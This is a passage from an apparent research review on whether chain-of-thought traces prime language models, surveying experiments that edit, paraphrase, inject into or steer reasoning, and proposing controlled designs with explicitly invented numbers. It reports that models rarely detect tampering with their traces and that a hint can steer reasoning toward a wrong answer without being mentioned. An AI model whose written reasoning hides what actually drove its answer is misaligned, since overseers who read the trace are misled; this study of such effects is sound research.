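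A model can detect a false step in a calculation because the step conflicts with the question, which remains in the context. It has no such check on the lists of scientists, because a list that omits Einstein still satisfies a request for five great scientists. An edited trace is therefore most likely to change what a model does when several answers are acceptable, as they often are when people ask for advice.

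A model can also work differently and still give the same answer, so an experimenter who looked only at final answers would miss the change. Inserting the Wikipedia text made the rest of the trace 53–167% longer in seven of the nine models, and more than 167% longer in the other two.

Recovery depended much more on the model that continued the trace than on the one that began it. With edits 30% of the way through, the smallest model recovered on 65.3% of problems when it continued its own traces. QwQ-32B, a much stronger model, recovered on 97.1% when it continued the small model's traces. When the small model continued traces begun by QwQ-32B, it recovered on only 67.1%, so a good opening did not give it an ability it lacked.

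### Do models notice the tampering?

If a model could tell that someone had edited its trace, its answer might change because it stopped trusting the trace or guessed that it was in an experiment. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the traces and asked four open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which ones had changed. They found little sign that the models could tell.

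When the researchers warned the models that someone might have edited the trace, the models' accuracy at spotting changes was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so. Without a warning, it was no better than chance. Accuracy was often poor even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace or replaced all of it with another model's reasoning. The models spotted changes in other models' traces about as well as in their own, so they don't seem to have relied on special knowledge of how they write.

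In another test, the researchers told the models that one step had changed and how, and asked them to find it. On questions from MMLU-Pro, the models found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5–89.5% of the time, but found paraphrased or deleted steps less than 10% of the time. In a related test, an inserted step that was on topic but didn't follow from the previous one was much harder to detect than an irrelevant one.

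This weakens the objection that answers change only because a model recognises someone else's words, but doesn't remove it, because a model can react to odd text without being able to report that anyone inserted it. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, models expressed doubt more often straight after most kinds of edit, and slightly more often even when the inserted step was correct. The rate usually returned to normal within about five sentences. Any inserted sentence, including a control sentence, is therefore likely to cause a short burst of doubt.

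### The same words in a new turn

Models do not follow every instruction in a trace. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took traces in which Qwen3-4B had failed to solve competition mathematics problems. They cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points, added a few words and let the model continue 16 times. The added words included "Wait", an instruction to solve the problem differently, and irrelevant words such as "turtle".

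With any of these additions inside the trace, the model succeeded about as often as with nothing added, so the instruction did no better than "turtle". When the researchers instead ended the model's turn at the same point and sent the same words as a new user message, the model succeeded substantially more often. They suggest that the model treats a few words after a long stretch of reasoning as part of that reasoning, but treats a new message as a request from outside.

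A new message changes the apparent speaker, but it also ends the old trace and makes the model begin a fresh reply, which might help whatever the message says. Responses had a fixed length, so some of the original traces may have failed because they hit the limit, and a fresh reply may get to an answer sooner. Testing an empty message, or one containing only "turtle", would show how much of the benefit comes from starting again.

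In contrast, the hints about Einstein worked very well inside the trace, but they only required the model to leave out a named person, which is easy to do and easy to check. A model told to find another method may try one and fail, and Jeon and colleagues counted only correct answers. Their result therefore shows that words inside a trace often fail to correct a calculation, not that models ignore those words.

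A single word can also have a large effect in the right place. von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after their edits to the logic problems. This raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was the opening of an unrelated train of thought, inserted a tenth of the way into the trace, but by only 0.9 points when it was a wrong step at the same point. "Wait" seems to help most when there is an obvious mistake to notice. The mistake in a failed solution may be one that the model would overlook even if it checked.

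### Shifts without an instruction

Some of the best evidence for the behaviour account comes from traces that never tell the model what to do. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For each of 40 questions on which the hint had made the wrong answer more common, they chose a trace that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the question, supplied the first part of the trace and let the model finish it.

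The model became more likely to give the professor's answer as it read more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They think the hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and that these effects accumulate in the trace. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, which suggests that it reconsidered less often.

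All the traces ended in the professor's answer, which limits what we can conclude. A trace that supports B will make B more likely whatever led the model to write it. The researchers could have compared these traces with ones in which the model reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If both kinds raised the probability of B at the same rate, their support for B would be enough to explain the increase. An early difference between them would be better evidence that the hint had changed how the model reasoned.

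In another experiment, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level computing job. They grouped similar sentences from thousands of traces and measured how much the chance of a yes changed after the model wrote each kind of sentence. For all eight CVs, a sentence such as "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" made a yes more likely, by between 1.2 and 7.5 percentage points. It contains no fact about the candidate and no recommendation. The researchers think it reminds the model that an interview requires a lower standard than a job offer.

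Many of the other effects are too small to interpret. "The candidate is John Smith" lowered the chance of a yes by up to 2.6 points for some CVs and raised it by 1.5 points for another, and it is hard to see why it would do either. An effect of one or two points on a single CV may be chance. The sentence about the interview differs because it shifted the chance of a yes in the same direction every time. Even so, it may have changed only how the model understood this question, without making the model more generous in general.

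The clearest sign of a wider shift is a change of style. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase a trace, the paraphrase kept the content but lost many expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text and 8% in what the reasoning model wrote next. The model became more confident in style without being instructed to. The Bayesian account would predict this, since a trace without hesitation is evidence that the writer is confident.

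Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including the insertion of false statements. It also shortened the traces of most models, some by about 60%, although Llama-Nemotron-8B's traces more than tripled in length. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the models made fewer corrections because they expressed less doubt. Adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the recovery rate on the logic problems by 3 percentage points, which gives this explanation some support. The paraphrases may also have lost details that the models needed, though the researchers checked 100 of them against the originals for changes in meaning.

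Neither copying nor obedience explains why a model would check its work less after reading a confident version of its own reasoning. But von Recum and colleagues followed each model only to the end of the problem it was already solving, so they did not test whether a confident start to an algebra problem would also make the model less careful with an unrelated question, such as one about leftover rice.

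## What evidence would tell priming from a trick?

Most of the results so far fit more than one explanation because the experiments changed several things at once. Switching on reasoning, for example, gives a model more text, more forward passes and often a different style of answer. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should separate these causes and decide in advance which result would favour each one. Wang's hypotheses are about reasoning in general, so they don't correspond exactly to the question of priming, but the experimental design is a good starting point.

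### Three hypotheses about reasoning

One of Wang's hypotheses is that reasoning takes place mainly in the model's hidden states, the activations that change from one forward pass to the next. If so, the written trace is only a partial record of that reasoning. A rival hypothesis is that the model reasons mainly through the written text, so changing the text's meaning should affect the answer more than any other intervention. The third is that most of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever the text contains.

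The extra-computation hypothesis matches one kind of trick, in which only the length of the trace matters. The written-text hypothesis is closest to the computation account, which holds that the model needs the results it has written down. An answer settled before the trace would favour the hidden-state hypothesis. But recall and changed behaviour involve both text and hidden states. If the sentence about short November days makes a model cautious, it does so by changing the hidden states. Evidence for either the written-text or the hidden-state hypothesis could therefore be evidence for priming.

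Wang's scheme also does not account for copying. If a model copied "So she will not be back in time" from an edited trace, the result would support the written-text hypothesis even though the copying was a trick.

Wang's design has six conditions: a baseline, a trace with relevant content, an equally long trace without it, a targeted change to the hidden states, a sham change of the same kind, and extra computation alone. Wang concludes that current evidence favours hidden states as a default, and reports tests on two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. With computation matched, the best method of changing hidden states scored 1.9 points higher than the closest alternative on school arithmetic. Written reasoning led by 2.3 points on questions where the model had to follow a written plan to retrieve documents, and extra computation led by 3.4 points on harder mathematics. These margins are small,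 and the set-up made some of the results likely. For example, a written plan is bound to matter if the model depends on it to find its evidence.

In a more direct comparison on the arithmetic problems, removing a selected hidden state while keeping the text did 4.9 points more damage than corrupting the text while keeping the state. That difference depends on how severely each intervention disrupts its target, and there is no common scale for comparing the two. This result also doesn't make the text irrelevant, because text can affect an answer only through hidden states.

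### What each account predicts

The table shows what should happen to a trace's effect on an answer when an experimenter changes the trace. "Kept" means the answers resemble those after the original trace, and "lost" means they go back to what they were without a trace.

| Change to the trace | Recall | Behaviour | Computation | Trick: length | Trick: copying or obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
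| No trace | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Short filler | Lost | Lost | Lost | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Filler of equal length | Lost | Lost | Mostly lost | Kept | Lost |
| Words shuffled | Partly kept | Partly kept | Kept if written results survive | Kept | Kept if the answer or instruction survives |
| Paraphrase | Kept | Kept if the tone survives | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Related facts without the answer | Kept | Lost, unless the facts set a tone | Partly kept | Kept if equally long | Lost |
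| Bare instruction | Lost | Possibly kept | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Opposite content | Weakened or reversed | Reversed | Reversed, unless the model checks | Kept | Reversed |
| Another model's trace | Kept if the reader has the facts stored | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Resampled trace with the same meaning | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

If the model's answer was fixed before the trace, none of these changes should affect it, unless the new text is strong enough to override it. The first row is the simplest test of that view.

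Few of the rows are decisive alone, so researchers need to combine them. For instance, a chain of thought with opposite content could reverse the answer through recall, behaviour, computation or copying. If the effect disappears when filler of the same length replaces the chain, length is not the cause. If the effect remains when the replacement is related facts that don't include the answer, copying is not the cause either, and recall becomes more likely.

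The test in the last row is a useful check, although it doesn't distinguish between the accounts. If a resampled trace with the same meaning has no effect, the original result probably came from an odd phrase or a single unusual trace. Using another model's trace is a similar check, but a stronger model's trace may contain facts that the tested model never learned.

### Carry-over without an instruction

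The table covers only the question discussed in the trace, but the behaviour account differs most from competing accounts on questions that don't come up in the trace.

*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text earlier in a conversation influences a model's later output. The model reads either an evocative paragraph on a theme, such as an Arctic expedition, or a dry technical one, such as a standard for shipping containers. It then reads two turns of neutral technical material, the same in both conditions, before doing a creative task such as inventing a name or a tagline. Another model judges how much the theme influenced the result. The paper reports moderate priming scores that differed little among the 17 models tested.

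The two paragraphs differ in style as well as theme, so a model might write more colourfully after the evocative one without being influenced by the Arctic. A third group of runs, with an evocative paragraph about a volcano, would separate the effect of style from that of theme. Also, a name that echoes a recent paragraph shows an association rather than a disposition such as caution. To test for caution, an experimenter could keep the same structure but use the trace about the November walk and the questions about leftover rice and lending money. Adding a question about a winter drive would show how far any shift spreads.

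Format can carry over too. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) reports an experiment that put numbers into the context of three Claude models and asked whom they would invite to a dinner party. Claude Haiku 4.5's guests hardly changed, while Claude Opus 4.6's shifted towards authoritarian and morally complex figures under some conditions. The paper also reports that a model imitated the format of the examples regardless of their meaning. A carry-over test therefore needs a control text with the same layout and neutral content.

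The trace must not contain an instruction that covers the new questions. Hao and colleagues inserted hints that named the item to leave out, so the model may have been obeying them. A bare instruction such as "Advise her not to go" is a useful comparison, because it should strongly affect advice about the walk but barely affect advice about rice. If the sentence about short days shifts the advice about rice more than the instruction does, obedience is a poor explanation.

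### Contrary evidence

Researchers can also measure how much of an effect remains after the model reads text that points the other way. In the earlier Bayesian example, the remark that a little darkness never hurt anyone multiplied the odds of boldness by six, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.6. If the model then reads a sentence that is six times as likely to come from a cautious adviser as from a bold one, the probability goes back to 0.2.

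The remark about darkness still has an effect, though. Without it, the cautious sentence would have lowered the probability to 0.04. We should therefore compare a primed and an unprimed model after both have read the cautious sentence. On the Bayesian account, the primed model's odds of boldness should still be six times higher. A model that was only following an instruction might drop that instruction completely when it reads a newer one.

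Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide evidence that influences combine in roughly this way. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example questions, answered in keeping with a persona such as a psychopath, and also steered its activations. They modelled the odds that the model would answer in character as

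log odds = b + a m + γ N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and the researchers estimated the other quantities from the data. The exponent allows for diminishing returns. If α were 0.5, sixteen examples would count four times as much as one. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. But it describes averages over many questions, steering had no clear effect on some other models, and Bigelow and colleagues used examples in place of reasoning traces.

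The kind of contrary evidence that changes a model's response can also separate recall from changed behaviour. If the model is told that the walk is in June, it should give up an answer based on a November sunset, but that correction gives it little reason to be less careful about rice.

### Removing the trace

Deleting the trace should end its effect, but the experimenter also has to delete whatever the model wrote under its influence, since a cautious answer left in the conversation could keep priming the model. The software must then reprocess the remaining text, because activations saved from the first run would still reflect the deleted trace.

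Researchers can also remove something from the prompt and keep the trace, which shows whether the trace passes on an influence from the prompt. Macar and colleagues did this with a professor's hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a related method, causal mediation analysis, to separate a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through a trace that never mentions the hint.

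Deleting only part of the context can reveal copying. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, studied repetition priming, in which seeing a word once affects how a model handles it later. They had 15 models classify words as living or non-living, showing each word four times with up to 15 other words in between. In the seven base models, the log-probability advantage of the right answer over the wrong one grew by 5.0 to 6.9 between the first and last appearance, regardless of how many words came between.

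When Ren and Wang left the repeated words in the context but replaced the earlier answers with dots, the gain fell to about 15% of its original size. Most of what looks like strong and lasting priming therefore depended on the answers, which the models could have copied. They also tested the models with the labels reversed, so that copying an old answer would give the wrong one. Three of the seven base models still did significantly better on words they had seen before, and this smaller effect is a better candidate for priming.

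The eight models trained to follow instructions showed smaller gains, which usually shrank as more words separated the repetitions. Without the earlier answers, these models generally did worse on repeated words than they had the first time. A priming effect found in a base model may therefore be absent or reversed in the version that people use.

### Blocking the proposed state

If a trace works by changing a particular internal state, preventing that change should weaken the effect. Ren and Wang tested this on attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each draw on earlier tokens in a different way. They ranked the heads by how well each head's attention to a word's earlier appearances predicted the gain, then disabled the top ten. The gain fell by 62% in the base version of Llama 3 and by 67% in a base Qwen 2.5 model. Disabling random heads reduced it by only 11% and 6%, respectively.

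This is good evidence that the base models' gains depend on looking back at the earlier word. But a model that copies an old answer also has to look back, so the test doesn't distinguish priming from copying.

To test the behaviour account, researchers could let the model read the whole trace and remove only the change the trace causes along a "caution" direction in the activations. If the account is right, advice about rice should return to normal, and the model should still be able to give the time of sunset. Wang adds that the state should appear before the decisive step in the text, and that restoring it should bring the effect back. Researchers should also read what the model writes after any such change, because the states that Mehrafarin and colleagues transplanted seem to have helped mainly by making the model reason again.

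### A worked example

The following design puts these tests together. All the numbers in it are invented.

The researchers collect 40 traces in which a model advises someone about a walk, a swim or a drive. They resample individual sentences to make a cautious, a neutral and a bold version of each trace, and discard any version that contains an instruction or a final answer. After each trace, the model answers 400 yes-or-no questions about food, money and household repairs, each in a separate run. The cautious answer is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a general preference for "no" would cancel out. The score is the percentage of cautious answers.

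| Text before the question | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| One line of filler | 30% | 34% |
| Filler as long as the trace | 32% | 38% |
| Cautious trace, words shuffled | 34% | 46% |
| Cautious trace, intact | 40% | 60% |

With reasoning off, the text appears in the prompt as extra context, as in one of Gekhman and colleagues' comparisons. The total effect is 30 points, from 30% in the top left to 60% in the bottom right. The researchers want to know how much of it comes from reasoning mode, length, individual words, and the meaning of those words in order. They can switch reasoning on before or after changing the text.

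| Part of the effect | Reasoning switched on first | Reasoning switched on last |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 34 − 30 = 4 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Length | 38 − 34 = 4 | 32 − 30 = 2 |
| Words | 46 − 38 = 8 | 34 − 32 = 2 |
| Meaning | 60 − 46 = 14 | 40 − 34 = 6 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

Both divisions are arithmetically correct, but meaning is the largest part in one and mode is the largest in the other. They differ because mode and text reinforce each other. Switching on reasoning adds 4 points by itself and the intact trace adds 10, but together they add 30, so the extra 16 points come from the combination. Averaging the two orders would credit mode with 12 points, but only by the convention of splitting those 16 points evenly. Reporting all eight scores would be better.

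The order of two influences can change how much credit each gets, even when they act independently. If two sentences each multiply the odds of a bold answer by six, the first raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 and the second raises it from 0.6 to 0.9. Whichever comes first gets credit for 40 percentage points and the other for 30. Working in log odds, as Bigelow and colleagues do, removes this problem but not the interaction in the worked example. Multiplying the separate effects of mode and text on the odds predicts 44% cautious answers, well short of 60%.

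The part labelled "meaning" is still ambiguous, because an intact trace is coherent as well as cautious. More conditions, all with reasoning on, help to show what is responsible:

| Condition | Cautious answers |
|---|---|
| Neutral trace, intact | 40% |
| Bold trace, intact | 27% |
| Instruction to advise against the walk, swim or drive, with filler to match the length | 41% |
| Cautious trace, deleted before the question | 34% |
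| Cautious trace, "caution" direction removed | 43% |
| Cautious trace, random direction removed | 59% |

Results like the following would be strong evidence that the traces had made the model more cautious. The neutral trace scores only 2 points higher than filler, so coherent text alone has little effect. The cautious trace raises the score by another 20 points, and the bold trace lowers it. An instruction about the original activity has little effect on other subjects. Deleting the trace returns the score to what it was with one line of filler, and removing the "caution" direction removes 17 of the 20 points.

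These results would not show how the trace made the model careful. It might have led the model to recall facts about accidents, which then made it careful, or it might have set a cautious tone directly. To distinguish the two, the researchers could compare the effect of a list of accident statistics in flat prose with that of a passage with a worried tone and no facts.

The number of traces limits the precision of the result. If the effect varies from trace to trace with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 40 traces has a standard error of at least 10 / √40, or about 1.6 points. Collecting more answers after the same traces can't reduce the error below that. An experiment with one trace and thousands of answers would measure only the effect of that trace.

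### Was the content already in the model?

Calderon and colleagues tested whether models had stored facts by giving them the passage that leads up to each fact. A more controlled test uses content that the model can't have stored.

An experimenter could invent a country with ten kings, choose their names in advance, give the model the first nine and ask for the tenth. The model can't recall the tenth name, so if it gives that name more often after the list than after filler, the list must contain a clue, perhaps a pattern in the names. Real lists may contain similar clues. An invented word can provide a similar test for behaviour. If "The days are drellish in the Highlands in November" made a model as cautious as the sentence about short days did, the effect would not depend on what the model had learned about short days.

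Comparing models trained with and without a fact is better still. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on almost the same English text, but added passages to the training data of one model in each pair. The passages included made-up biographies with nine details, such as a name, a nationality and a birthday. They chose at random how often each passage appeared, from never to 256 times. They built the models to study memorisation, but the pairs would also suit a test of factual priming.

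Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both models in a pair have to give a person's birthday after reading either filler or other details from the biography. The model trained on the biography improves from 22% with filler to 40% with the details. Its twin improves from 2% to 3%. The effect that depends on stored knowledge is then

(40 − 22) − (3 − 2) = 17 points

The question should ask for a detail that is hard for the twin to guess, such as a birthday. The twin could often guess a nationality from the name, because the researchers picked names to suit each nationality. The details should also appear in new words and a new order, or the trained model might just continue a passage it had memorised.

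*Memory Dial* (2026) trains a family of models with the same architecture and data, varying only how strongly the training encourages memorisation. If related facts help by priming, their benefit should depend on this setting for texts the models saw in training, but not for new texts. The benefit may be greatest at intermediate settings, because a model that has barely stored a fact has little to recall, while one that has stored it very well can answer without help.

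### Results that would count against priming

Recall would not explain an effect if true facts on an unrelated subject helped the model as much as related ones. It also would not explain the effect if related facts helped a model that had never seen the answer as much as one that had.

The behaviour account would be hard to defend if cautious and bold traces shifted unrelated advice in the same direction by the same amount. It would also fail if the shift appeared only on questions that the trace answered or gave instructions about. A null result counts only if it is precise. An estimated shift between −1 and +1 points is good evidence that the trace has no broad effect, but an estimate between −8 and +10 points is very weak evidence.

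Any of these results would apply only to the traces and models in the experiment, since a trace could prime a model on one question and not on another. But if the same failures appeared across many tasks and models, there would be little reason to keep using the word "priming".

### Confounds that remain

Unnatural edits can spoil even a careful experiment. The best protection is to resample one sentence at a time, leaving the text before it unchanged. If researchers instead compare separately generated traces with and without a cautious sentence, the traces will also differ in other ways. However, resampling rarely produces some sentences that would be useful in an experiment, because the model almost never writes them.

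A trace can also leak the answer through clues that a text search for the answer would miss. One check is to show only the trace, not the question, to people who don't know the subject or to a weaker model that lacks the relevant fact, and ask them to guess the answer from a list. If either does better than chance, the trace contains a clue, although the model in the experiment may not have used it.

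When a model judges the answers, it should be given only the question and the answer, with no indication of which condition they came from. A judge that also reads the trace is exposed to the same prime and may rate an answer as cautious when it isn't. Calderon and colleagues found that graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 98.2% of the time. That is reassuring for short factual answers, but two models can share a bias, and whether a product name evokes the Arctic is more subjective than whether a date is right.

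Backup routes inside the network make failed blocking experiments hard to interpret. Suppose a cautious trace affects the answer through two internal states, either of which is enough. Removing the first might lower the share of cautious answers from 60% to 58%, removing the second to 57%, and removing both to 41% (these numbers are also invented). Researchers who tested one state at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. When Ren and Wang disabled the top ten heads in the instruction-following version of Llama 3, the gain from repetition fell only from 2.05 to 1.97. The model may have had other routes to the earlier words, or the gain may have had a different cause.

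Blocking a state at one sentence may achieve little if the model writes the same idea again two sentences later. Macar and colleagues found that models often restated an idea after the researchers had removed it. The experimenter therefore has to keep the block in place for the rest of the trace, and then check that it hasn't simply made the model worse at answering questions.
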